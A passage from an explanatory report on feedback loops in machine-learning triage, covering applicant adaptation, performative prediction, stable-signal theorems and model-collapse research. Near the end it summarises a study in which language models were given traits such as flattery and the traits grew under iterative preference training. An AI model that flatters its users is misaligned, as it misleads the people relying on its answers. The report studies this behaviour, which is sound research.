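They illustrate one round with ten cases. The college starts with four training cases, two positive and two negative, so the positive share is 0.5. Four new applicants improve their features to pass the current model. Three are now truly qualified, but the model labels all four as positive. The college also adds two human-labelled cases, one positive and one negative. The positive share is now seven out of ten, or 0.7, so the next model will be more likely to accept applicants. With correct labels, the share would have been 0.6, so half of the rise is real improvement and half is error.

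In any round, the new positive share is the average of the shares in the old training set, the model-labelled cases and the human-labelled cases, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose N is 2,000 and K is 100. After the first update, the training set has 4,100 cases, half of them positive. If the model then accepts 70% of the adapted applicants (an invented figure), the next training set has 2,050 + 1,400 + 50 = 3,500 positives out of 6,200, or 56%. The resulting model accepts applicants more readily. As applicants adapt to it, it accepts more of them, and the positive share rises again.

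Xie and Zhang follow two quantities. The acceptance rate, a_t, is the share of applicants the model accepts. The qualification rate, q_t, is the share who are truly qualified after they adapt. They prove three main results, each for the average over many possible training sets:

- Acceptance rises every round: a_t > a_{t−1}.
- If K/N is below some threshold, a_t tends to 1, so the model ends up accepting everyone. They don't calculate the threshold, and they note that it could be very small.
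- Under certain conditions, true qualification falls or stays level after the first round: q_{t+1} ≤ q_t for t ≥ 1. It never drops below its level before anyone adapted, q_0.

The share of applicants who are qualified falls because a more generous model gives people less reason to improve. A student who once had to master calculus to get in may now need only algebra. The result requires that applicants be at least as common near the pass mark as further below it, and that each further improvement raise the chance of being qualified by at least as much as the one before. Without these conditions, the share might not fall.

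The gap between acceptance and qualification depends on how strictly people label the K cases. If they are accurate or too generous, the gap grows under the same conditions. If they are too strict, the gap shrinks at first because the model's increasing acceptance rate offsets their strictness, but it may grow again later.

### How well the simulations support the proofs

The main simulations use N = 2,000 and K = 100 and last 15 rounds, with results averaged over 100 runs. Applicants have two features that follow a bell curve, and half of them are qualified at the start. Acceptance rose throughout, and qualification fell after the first round, even though this setting doesn't meet the conditions for the proof about qualification. Xie and Zhang found the same pattern with evenly spread features and with cases generated from a German credit dataset. The trends also held when they varied K/N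 from 0 to 0.3. With no human labels, acceptance came close to 1 after tens of rounds.

Two more tests used credit card applications (50 runs) and the incomes of over 150,000 Californians (10 runs). The credit card data violates all the assumptions of the proofs. Its trends were less smooth and varied more between runs, but still roughly matched the theory.

This evidence comes from theory and simulation, not the field. Even in the tests on real datasets, the researchers fitted distributions to the data, drew simulated applicants from them, and had those applicants adapt according to the theory. The simulations show that the proven results still hold when some assumptions are violated, but they can't show that real applicants or institutions behave this way.

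The appendix relaxes several other assumptions. The trends don't change much when applicants know the rule only roughly, or when the college trains only on the latest round's cases. When applicants don't adapt at all, acceptance and qualification stay much steadier, so most of the drift comes from the combination of adaptation and model-made labels.

The model also has no limit on places, which matters for most triage. A journal with 200 slots can't accept every submission, so its editors would raise the pass mark as scores rose. The same drift would then probably appear as score inflation, with more and more submissions scoring near the top.

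### If AI changes only the polish

Xie and Zhang assume that adaptation is real improvement, so an applicant who raises her features to a certain level is as likely to be qualified as someone who was already there. This may be reasonable for a student who takes harder courses, but not for an applicant who only used AI to polish her cover letter. The appendix has no variant in which changes are only cosmetic.

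Under this algorithm, acceptance would rise by the same amount even if every improvement were fake. The training set consists of old cases, cases labelled by the model, and human-labelled cases from before anyone adapted, so it never includes the true quality of an adapted applicant. Fake improvements would therefore produce exactly the same training data. Only the qualification rate would differ, because it would stay at q_0 from the start.

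In the ten-case example, two of the four new applicants would be qualified instead of three. The correct positive share would then be 0.5, and the whole rise to 0.7 would be error. Cosmetic changes make the model wrong sooner, but the long-run result could be the same as with real improvements. Once the model accepts everyone, nobody needs to improve, so qualification falls back to q_0.

The results then depend heavily on which cases people label. In the main version, people label unadapted cases, perhaps from public or historical records. For prose, that would mean text from before language models. The college learns nothing about polished applications from these labels. Xie and Zhang also consider human labels on adapted cases, and prove that acceptance is then at least as high in every round. But this follows from their assumption that adapted applicants really are better, and people correctly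 label them as such.

With cosmetic changes, the effect could reverse. Careful reviewers would mark weak but polished applications as negative, and the model could learn from these labels that polish is no longer a sign of merit. There would be only 100 such labels a round against 2,000 from the model, so they might need extra weight in training. Reviewers who mistook polish for merit would instead add to the drift. The experts gave AI-written admissions essays lower marks than the scoring software did, which is some reason for hope, but they were trained raters working from a rubric.

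### Labelling by chance

Having the model choose labels at random in proportion to their probability, instead of always choosing the most likely one, can remove much of the drift. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers, where two thirds are nurses, one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse". If those labels enter the next training set, the share of nurses rises above two thirds. If the model instead labels a random two thirds of the photographs "nurse" and the rest "doctor", individual labels are often wrong, but the proportions stay right.

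They prove a limit on how far such a loop can drift. Each round adds m human-labelled and k model-labelled cases. If a model's average output differs from the average in its training data by at most δ, and this error doesn't grow as the data accumulate, then the total bias is at most

((m + k) / m) × δ

The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model labels, and 5δ with 80% model labels. Xie and Zhang's main simulations use 100 human labels and 2,000 model labels. That mix would give a limit of 21δ, so an error of 2 percentage points could in principle grow to 42. The proof assumes that the inputs never change, so it doesn't cover applicants who adapt.

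Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on images and text. One image classifier started with almost no bias. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, its overprediction of the most common class grew by only 0.8 percentage points by the end. Its accuracy also rose because the training set kept growing, so an operator watching only accuracy would have missed the bias. This classifier always gave its most likely answer, but models that fit their training data almost perfectly can behave as if they were sampling their answers.

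The results were much worse on another task. In photographs of activities where 70% of the people were women, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rate rose to 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and to 95% when half did. Even a large share of human labels didn't help much when the first model was already so biased.

One text experiment compared a language model that sampled its words with one that searched for the most likely sentence, using the number of quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with search, which was more than the theoretical limit. The limit isn't guaranteed to hold for search, because its outputs don't necessarily match the proportions in the training data.

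Xie and Zhang test whether sampling still works when applicants adapt. Their remedy labels each stored case positive with probability equal to its score. If 100 applicants have adapted until their score is 0.6, the usual method labels all 100 positive. The remedy labels about 60 positive and 40 negative, so the next model again learns that such applicants are qualified 60% of the time. The random labelling affects only the training data, and the ordinary pass mark still decides each application.

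They prove that the relationship between features and labels then stays the same as in the human labels, provided the model fits its data perfectly. In the simulations, acceptance and qualification became much steadier, and the remaining gap was about the size of the human labellers' bias.

The remedy stops the drift by making the model's labels repeat the rate it has learned, which also preserves that bias. Suppose 50% of applicants from one region are qualified, but human labellers mark only 40% as qualified. The model learns the 40% rate, labels 40% of such applicants positive, and learns the same rate again when it is retrained. Xie and Zhang prove that if two groups are alike except for the labellers' bias, the difference in their acceptance rates persists under the remedy. Ordinary retraining eventually removes the difference, but only by accepting everyone.

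Cosmetic polish causes a similar problem. Suppose 60% of applicants with a certain score used to be good, but AI has since raised so many weak applicants to that score that only 30% are good now. Sampling would still label 60% of them positive, because the old human labels imply that rate. The model would be stable but wrong until a person judged the polished applications.

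## What repeated retraining converges to

A college that uses Xie and Zhang's sampling remedy can end up with a model that has stopped drifting but is still wrong about polished applications. Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data on which they are later judged and retrained. Researchers in this field distinguish between whether a model settles and whether the result is any good. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt founded the field in 2020, and most of its results are mathematical proofs.

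Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to economists who asked in the 1950s whether a published forecast could still come true. Suppose a party wins 45% of the vote if a poll predicts 30%, and 55% if the poll predicts 70%. If the result changes smoothly with the prediction, some prediction in between must come true exactly, because the result is above the prediction at 30% and below it at 70%.

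### Stable points and optimal models

Write D(θ) for the submissions and labels an institution receives while it uses the model with parameters θ, and Risk(θ, D) for that model's average error on data D. Retraining on the latest data, which the literature calls repeated risk minimisation, then means:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_t))

A stable point θ_S is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. The performatively optimal model θ_O has the lowest error after deployment, counting the change it causes in the data:

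- θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S))
- θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

An operator can check for stability by refitting the model to current data and seeing whether it changes. Checking for optimality is much harder, because the current data don't show which submissions would arrive under a different model.

Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove that the stable model and the optimal model can be far apart even in very simple problems. In one of their problems, shown here with invented figures, a model predicts a single number, θ, for every case, and the outcomes then have an average and a standard deviation of 1 + 0.5θ. Retraining sets θ to the latest average, so a model that starts at 0 moves to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. It is stable at 2 because the outcomes then average 2, but their standard deviation is also 2, so the average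 squared error is 4. Under the original model, which predicted 0, outcomes had an average and a standard deviation of 1, so the average squared error was 1 + 1 = 2, the lowest possible for any θ.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data a stable model produces never contradict it. They also say a model can predict well either by fitting the data better, which they call learning, or by changing the data into something easier to predict, which they call steering. Predicting 0 works by steering. An institution wouldn't always want steering, because a triage model might reach a very low error by scaring off unusual applicants.

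### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if

ε < γ/β

The three symbols measure different parts of the loop:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between two sets of data is, roughly, how far the average case has to move to turn one set into the other.
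- β is the smoothness of the error. It limits how much a case's pull on the parameters can change when the case itself changes.
- γ is the curvature of the error around its minimum. The higher it is, the more firmly the data hold the parameters in place.

The proof tracks how the difference between two models changes in one round of retraining. If their parameters differ by d, the resulting data differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the loss differ by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the retrained models differ by at most ρd, where ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, each retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining leaves the stable point unchanged, so repeated retraining brings every other model toward it. With ρ = 0.5, less than 1% of the original distance remains after seven rounds.

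The theorem assumes unlimited data each round. Kabra and Patel show that with a fixed number of cases per round, the model fluctuates around the stable point indefinitely, because each round's sampling error affects the next round's data. In their example, a feedback strength of 0.5 makes the long-run squared error a third larger than without feedback, and 0.9 makes it over five times larger. Collecting more cases each round removes the error, as does increasing the penalty on changes from the previous model over time.

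Two extensions bring the theorem closer to real triage. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) cover models whose error lacks the curvature that the original proof needs. They prove that retraining still converges, at least to the neighbourhood of a stable model, if similar predictions lead to similar data and every model's data cover the same range of cases. They tested this on simulated people who redraw their easily changed features after a rejection, much as an author might revise and resubmit.

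The other extension, *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), allows for changes that the model didn't cause. Only the shift caused by the model counts towards ρ, so if outside changes account for 40% of the shift, the data can be about 1.7 times as sensitive to the model before the guarantee fails. But outside changes, such as a new language model that alters everyone's prose, also move the stable point, so retraining has to keep following it.

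### Cut-offs and strong influence

Triage usually involves a cut-off, such as a pass mark, so a small change in a score can cause a large change in what happens next. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where pupils' chances of graduating jump at the predicted probability below which schools step in. No finite ε describes such a jump, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

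A stable point may not exist. Suppose a benefits office helps only claimants whose predicted chance of a good outcome is 0.5 or less. Suppose also that claimants who get help always do well and those who don't always do badly. If the model predicts 0 for everyone, everyone gets help and does well. The retrained model then predicts 1, so nobody gets help and everyone does badly. The next model predicts 0 again, and the cycle never ends. The spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues simulated similarly alternated between two levels.

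When the influence is smooth but strong, a stable point exists but may be impractical to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding one is PPAD-complete once ρ is even slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model. This is a worst-case result, so a particular triage model with strong feedback may still converge.

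An operator can bring ρ back below 1 with stronger regularisation, which increases γ by penalising large model parameters. The same paper warns that this can eliminate the meaningful stable points. An extreme penalty would leave a model that gives everyone almost the same score.

Farina and Perdomo avoid these problems by letting the institution choose at random among several models. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, the models that many standard learning methods produce over time form a stable mixture, however the models influence the data. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower error on the data the mixture produced.

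The benefits office can get a stable mixture of models by retraining on all its past data instead of only the latest round. Its predictions then run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5. The office gives help under about half of the models and not under the rest, so outcomes average 0.5, which matches the prediction. Although the mixture is stable, whether a claimant gets help depends on which model the office happens to draw.

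The remaining difficulty is the number of models the institution has to deploy. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method for which this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and proves that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. Even for a model with seven weights, like the admissions tool that Isley and colleagues built, the formula gives around 30 deployments for 1% accuracy, ignoring constant factors. An institution that retrains once a year would need decades. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixture gives a single stable model, so the institution doesn't need to randomise.

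### Hardt's stable signal

A more optimistic result concerns what is left in the labels when the model's influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that submissions with features x receive labels that average

a × f*(x) + b × f(x)

Here f is the deployed model's score, and f* is the stable signal, the part of the labels that does not depend on the deployed model. The strength of the signal is a, which must be positive, and the strength of the feedback is b. At a funding agency, f* could be the reviewers' own view of a proposal's merit, and b would measure how much a high score makes reviewers judge the proposal more favorably.

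A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average label, so each retraining gives

f_{t+1} = a × f* + b × f_t

Suppose two applications have merits of 1 and 2, but the first model wrongly scores them 2 and 1. Let a be 0.4 and b be 0.5. The new scores are 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4 for the first application and 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3 for the second. The next retraining gives 1.1 and 1.45, which is the right order, and the scores then approach 0.8 and 1.6. The loop corrects the ranking because each round halves the original error but again adds 0.4 times the merit.

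In general, the scores converge to a/(1 − b) times the stable signal when b is between −1 and 1. They rank the applications correctly but are on the wrong scale, so an agency with a fixed pass mark of 1.7 would reject the second application even though its true merit is 2.

In this model, the best score for each kind of submission is the average label for that kind. That average doesn't depend on how many submissions of that kind arrive, so the best scores stay the same even if weak proposals triple after a new writing tool comes out. This result requires a scoring model flexible enough to score each kind correctly. If the scoring model is simpler, such as a weighted sum of features, it has to match the true relationship exactly.

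An operator could measure the feedback by comparing the scores from three successive models. The first application's score changed by −0.6 and then by −0.3, so b is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Subtracting the feedback from the second model's score leaves the signal, 1.4 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.4. Dividing the signal by 1 − b gives the final score, 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, without further retraining. This works only if nothing else changes between the three models. If applicants switch to a new language model in the meantime, the ratio no longer measures b.

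### Feedback too strong to correct itself

If b is exactly 1, no stable point exists. In the example, the first application's score rises by 0.4 every round and the second's by 0.8, both without limit, although the second overtakes the first in the third round.

With b = 1.5, the first application's lead grows, and retraining never corrects the ranking. A stable point exists at scores of −0.8 and −1.6, but it also ranks the better application last, and retraining would stay there only if it started there. A stable point of the original problem is therefore not always worth finding.

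Hardt proves that either of two changes restores the right ranking. Regularisation adds a penalty of δ times the squared score to the error, which divides every new score by 1 + δ:

f_{t+1} = (a × f* + b × f_t) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so δ = 2b is always enough for positive feedback. Normalisation instead rescales the whole set of scores to a fixed length after each round, which keeps their proportions. It works for any positive b, unless the scores start exactly opposite to the signal.

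| Round | b = 0.5 | b = 1.5 | b = 1.5, regularised (δ = 3) | b = 1.5, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.89, 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.40, 1.30 | 3.40, 2.30 | 0.85, 0.58 | 0.83, 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.10, 1.45 | 5.50, 4.25 | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.76, 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.95, 1.53 | 8.65, 7.18 | 0.26, 0.36 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.88, 1.56 | 13.38, 11.56 | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.66, 0.75 |
| Limit | 0.80, 1.60 | None | 0.16, 0.32 | 0.45, 0.89 |

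(In the last column, the merits are also scaled to a length of 1. The two near-ties still slightly favour the first application.)

Regularisation works here because smaller scores have less influence on the labels. This is plausible if staff respond to the size of a score. But if they read the top fifth of a queue, dividing every score by four doesn't change the order of the queue, so the model has as much influence as before. For most triage, the result for normalised scores is probably the better guide.

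Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on an item's quality, and concludes that retraining will eventually settle on quality. With those weights, however, normalised retraining is only guaranteed to remove a tenth of the error per round (measured by the tangent of half the angle between the scores and the signal), so it could take 44 rounds to get below 1%. That is about six weeks for a video platform that retrains every day, but 44 years for an agency that retrains every year.

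### What triage does to this result

Hardt's theorems are proved for a formula, and nobody has tested them on a deployed triage system. Apart from one proved example, the consequences below are inferences from the formulas.

For every kind of case, the labels need some input that doesn't come from the model. If the database stores the model's own score as the label, a is 0 and b is 1, so the wrong scores of 2 and 1 never change. If reviewers open only applications like the first, and applications like the second keep their model-made labels, the first score improves but the second stays at 1 whatever the application's merit. Regularisation makes this worse, because it shrinks scores towards zero when they have no independent signal.

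Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that leaving out the rejected cases doesn't solve the problem. In their example, every applicant would succeed if accepted. A model with one parameter, θ ≥ 0, scores the common kind of applicant (90% of the total) at −θ and the rare kind at θ, and accepts anyone who scores at least 0. With labels for everyone, the best θ is 0, which treats both kinds alike. But if the first model has even a slightly positive θ, it accepts only the rare kind, all of whom succeed, and retraining raises θ as far as it can go. The model then predicts with the highest possible confidence that the common kind will fail, even though no applicant has adapted and the intake hasn't changed.

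Valdrighi and colleagues show that an operator who can put upper and lower bounds on rejected applicants' chances can limit this error. The limit is tighter when the model rejects fewer people and when the bounds are narrower.

New AI-written text may also violate an assumption of Hardt's proof. The mix of submissions may change freely, but no kind of submission may appear or disappear altogether. A new language model may produce a combination of fluent prose and thin content that hardly existed before. The average label for such text is unknown until someone labels some of it, so the triage model's first scores for it are guesses based on other text. If people then label these submissions independently, the argument can start again with the new kind included.

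Even in the best case, the stable signal is whatever the labels consistently reward, which may not be merit. Suppose reviewers never see the model's score but are impressed by polish. If the first application has 1 point of merit and 3 of polish, and the second has 2 points of merit and no polish, their signals are 4 and 2. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the scores converge to 3.2 and 1.6, and further retraining entrenches the wrong ranking. If reviewers learned to discount polish, the signal would change, and retraining would shift the scores accordingly.

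Uneven feedback can do similar damage even when the reviewers' own judgements are right. Hardt lets b vary between kinds of case, so the limit for each kind depends on its own b. Staff might follow the score closely in a field they know little about and mostly ignore it in their own. Suppose b is 0.8 for the first application, whose true merit is 1, and 0.2 for the second, whose true merit is 2. The original wrong scores of 2 and 1 are then already stable, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2 and 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. Retraining never corrects the ranking, even though true merit has the same weight in both labels.

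### Why Hardt and Xie and Zhang reach different conclusions

In Hardt's model, a small stable signal is enough to correct the ranking eventually. Xie and Zhang prove that a college with some human labels can still drift towards accepting everyone. These results are compatible because the labels come from different sources. In Hardt's model, every average label includes some of the stable signal and rises in proportion to the score. Most of Xie and Zhang's labels are the previous model's accept-or-reject decisions, which turn a score of 0.6 into a label of 1.

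A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 30% of the applicants with certain features are qualified, but the model gives them a score of 0.6. People label 10% of these cases accurately, and the model labels the rest. If the model's labels are random draws that match its score, the next score is

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.57

This is Hardt's formula with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, and repeating it brings the score slowly down to 0.3. If the labels are decisions with a pass mark of 0.5, all of the model's labels are positive, and the next score is

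0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.93

The score then stays at 0.93, because the next model also accepts everyone in this group. A starting score of 0.4 would instead fall to 0.03 and stay there. People would have to label more than 71% of these cases to bring the score of 0.6 back below the pass mark. Xie and Zhang's threshold for the ratio of human to model labels works similarly.

The calculation also suggests why Xie and Zhang's model drifts towards acceptance rather than rejection. Applicants who adapt improve just enough to pass, so they all receive positive labels. When applicants don't adapt, decisions round some scores up and others down, which fits the much steadier rates Xie and Zhang found in that case.

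Their sampling remedy removes the rounding, so the model-generated labels again rise in proportion to the score, as in Hardt's formula. The stable signal then comes entirely from the human labels, including any outdated reward for polish.

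## What model collapse research does and does not show about triage

In the loops described so far, a model labels submissions that somebody else wrote. Public concern about AI systems that learn from AI output has mostly focused on a different loop, in which a generator, such as a language model, trains on text or images that earlier generators produced. Researchers call the resulting degradation model collapse. Much of what institutions receive is now machine-written, but most of the research is not evidence that their triage models will collapse too, because it studies models that produce their own training data.

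### How a generator loses rare cases

A generator learns from a finite sample, which can miss rare cases. Suppose 1 in 500 of the job applications a model learned from came from a nurse who became a programmer, and the model writes 1,000 new applications that reproduce this rate on average. The expected number describing such a career is two, but there is a 14% chance (0.998^1000) that none will. If none do, and developers train the next model on those 1,000 applications alone, neither that model nor later ones trained only on its output can recover the missing career.

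Even if the career survives, its share has changed by chance, perhaps to 1 or 4 in 1,000, and there is a similar risk of losing it in the next round. If every model reproduces the shares in its training data, the chance that the career has vanished is about 54% after five rounds and 71% after ten.

Common cases can disappear in the same way, but much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the average number of rounds until only one kind of case is left grows in proportion to the number of samples per round. With 1,000 applications a round, this takes on the order of a thousand rounds. They estimate that, with the amounts of text large language models learn from, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of such a total collapse.

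### Replacing old data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2023 preprint and a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later version on text generated by the one before it. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later versions also began to produce text that the original model would never have generated.

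The outcome depends heavily on whether the old data is kept. In early experiments like this one, researchers discarded the existing data after each round and trained the next model only on new output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead kept the real data and added each round's generated data to it. Error on real data then stayed within limits, whereas it kept growing when each round's data replaced the last. In the job application example, the real applications from nurses would still be in the training data after ten rounds.

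Other researchers have since proved this for simple models. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, restate one such proof for data that follow a bell curve. If each round replaces the last, the variance shrinks to zero. If everything stays in the pool and each round adds n cases, the variance settles, on average, at this fraction of its original value:

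sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

This is 84% for n = 10 and 98% for n = 100. Some developers take an intermediate approach and train each model on a fixed-size sample from a growing pool. Error seems to stabilise in that case too, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three define collapse by the model's error on real data, which must rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit, depending on the definition. Four concern the distribution of the model's output: variety shrinks to nothing, whole groups of cases vanish or merge, rare cases vanish, or the model produces things that real data would never contain. Under the last, a model has collapsed if extra data no longer improves it at the usual rate.

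Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate that last definition with figures from a theoretical model. Cutting the error to a tenth normally takes ten times as much data, for example 10,000 cases instead of 1,000. If 10% of the data is synthetic, the same reduction takes 100,000 cases.

Researchers who define model collapse differently can disagree about the same result. In a 2023 experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues kept adding to an image generator's training data, but its error still doubled by the fifth round before levelling off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that keeping data prevents collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

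Schaeffer and colleagues expect large language models to lose some rare cases, though they don't know how many or how fast. They don't expect error to grow catastrophically or without limit, because developers keep their old data and improve its quality. Schaeffer and Koyejo also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. For a triage model, the forecast about rare cases matters more, because a model can get those cases wrong while its average error hardly changes.

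### How fast real data corrects an error

A separate question is how quickly real data can correct a model that starts out wrong. Hardt answers it for language models that train on a mixture of fresh real text and the current model's output. Let λ be the generated share. For any given piece of text, the probabilities for the next word then follow

next model = (1 − λ) × truth + λ × current model

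Each round therefore multiplies the remaining error by λ. With 10% fresh real data, λ is 0.9, so about 35% of the initial error remains after ten rounds.

The correction is far slower if developers keep all past data, because the pool still holds everything that earlier models wrote. New real text makes up 10% of each round's additions but a shrinking share of the whole pool. Hardt proves that the error then falls only like t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds and 0.1 is the share of new real text in each round's additions. If the starting pool is as large as one round's additions, 81% of the error remains after ten rounds. Halving the error takes more than a thousand rounds with the full pool, compared with seven when developers use only the latest data.

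The fresh share can shrink and still remove the whole error, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. When each model trains only on the latest mixture, shares of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on are enough, because their sum grows without limit. If the share starts at 10% and halves every round, about four fifths of the original error never goes away.

Hardt's analysis assumes unlimited data in each round, so it leaves out the finite-sample error that drives collapse. With no fresh data, λ is 1 and the formula gives a model that never changes, whereas the model that wrote job applications would lose rare careers by chance. Keeping all past data therefore limits the damage from chance but also preserves any errors that were there at the start.

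This result applies to triage almost unchanged, because the probability of a word given the preceding text can be replaced with the probability of a label given a submission. The formula is then the same as the one behind the stable-signal theorem. In the earlier example, applications are scored at 0.6 when only 30% are good, people supply 10% of the labels, and the rest are drawn at random to match the score. After ten rounds, the score falls to 0.40 if the operator trains on the latest cases alone, but only to 0.54 if the operator keeps the full archive. Full archives did better in the simulations by Adam and colleagues because those archives started with correct labels.

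### A triage model does not write its own intake

Most of the other results for generators don't apply directly to triage models, which only score or label text from elsewhere. A generator produces whole training examples, so a kind of text that vanishes from its output also vanishes from the next model's data. If a triage model gives low scores to nurses who became programmers, they can still apply again next year.

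However, the language models that applicants write with are generators. If their output became less varied, submissions would become more uniform even if the triage model stayed the same. The convergence of grant proposals that Qian and colleagues found is consistent with this, but it could also come from many applicants using the same few tools, without any model collapse.

In a closer theoretical parallel, models supply the labels but don't change the inputs. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, study a group of models that learn from one another's output. In their main example, each model fits a linear regression to inputs that other models have labelled. They define collapse as a model's error growing without limit compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

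They prove that collapse depends on which models learn from which. Real data and models that are no longer updated are stable sources. A model collapses if it has no link to a stable source, or if it learns, directly or through others, from a model that has none. In one example, three models learn only from each other, and a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three. All four collapse, even if real data makes up 99% of the fourth model's training set.

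This happens because every round adds new sampling error, and nothing corrects the isolated models. For simplicity, suppose there is one isolated model, and its squared error grows by one unit a round. A second model, whose own sampling error contributes one unit of squared error, takes 10% of its labels from the isolated model and 90% from people. It inherits a tenth of the isolated model's error, and therefore a hundredth of its squared error. The second model's total squared error doubles after 100 rounds and keeps growing. If it takes half of its labels from the isolated model, its squared error doubles after only four rounds.

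The theorem can be used to predict whether a model will collapse, but not how soon. If an employer retrains once a year and gets a tenth of its labels from an isolated vendor model, its squared error would take a century to double. The proof also assumes that the amount of data per round grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A vendor model that nobody updates wouldn't cause this kind of collapse, but the employer's model would still learn its unchanging mistakes.

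### Traits that mostly stay the same

A slight tendency in one model could grow stronger in each successor. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving language models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or cynicism about human nature, then training each new model on its predecessor's output. A step is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Another language model rated the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth round or later as amplification.

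When models trained on free-form documents, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials. It was also rare when they trained on answers to users' questions, and small changes could remove it. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learnt it from 24 examples, but faded to almost nothing with 26. In ten repeats with the same first model but new random choices, optimism never grew again, while flattery did so five times. With more data, traits mostly held steady, in one case for 20 rounds. Models whose traits grew often ended up writing repetitive fragments or strings of emojis.

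Preference training was the exception. The researchers trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, starting from the predecessor's parameters. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, often while the text stayed fairly coherent. When the researchers instead restarted from the original model in every round, the growth mostly disappeared.

These experiments and their datasets were small, and none of the models did triage. They still give an operator some reason to train each new triage model from the same starting point instead of repeatedly adjusting the last one. Restarting removes only the influence carried by the old parameters, so if the archive contains the old model's decisions, the new model will still learn from them.

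### Sorting real text after training on generated text

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, come closest to a test of triage, because they trained a model on generated text and then had it sort real text. They first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. In each round after that, the model wrote a new set of biographies and the researchers trained on that set.

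The model wrote each biography either by continuing the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real one or by imitating three real examples. In some runs, the researchers continued training the latest model, while in others they used it only to write the biographies and restarted training from an earlier model. They tested the model by having it read real biographies and choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician.

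The table shows the results after five rounds. The gender gap measures how unequally the model recognised men and women in the same profession, with 0 meaning no difference. The last column is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

| Training | Source of each biography | Correct profession | Gender gap | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
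| Real biographies only (start) | People | 80.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Continued from latest model | Real opening | 77.4% | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued from latest model | Three examples | 71.7% | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Restarted each round | Real opening | 78.0% | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Restarted each round | Three examples | 81.8% | 18.9 | 37.3% |

Sorting held up better than general knowledge. In three of the four versions, the model's accuracy at choosing professions ended within three percentage points of where it started, but the gender gap clearly grew. In the fourth, the gap rose to 18.8 by the second round, then fell while the model became worse at almost everything.

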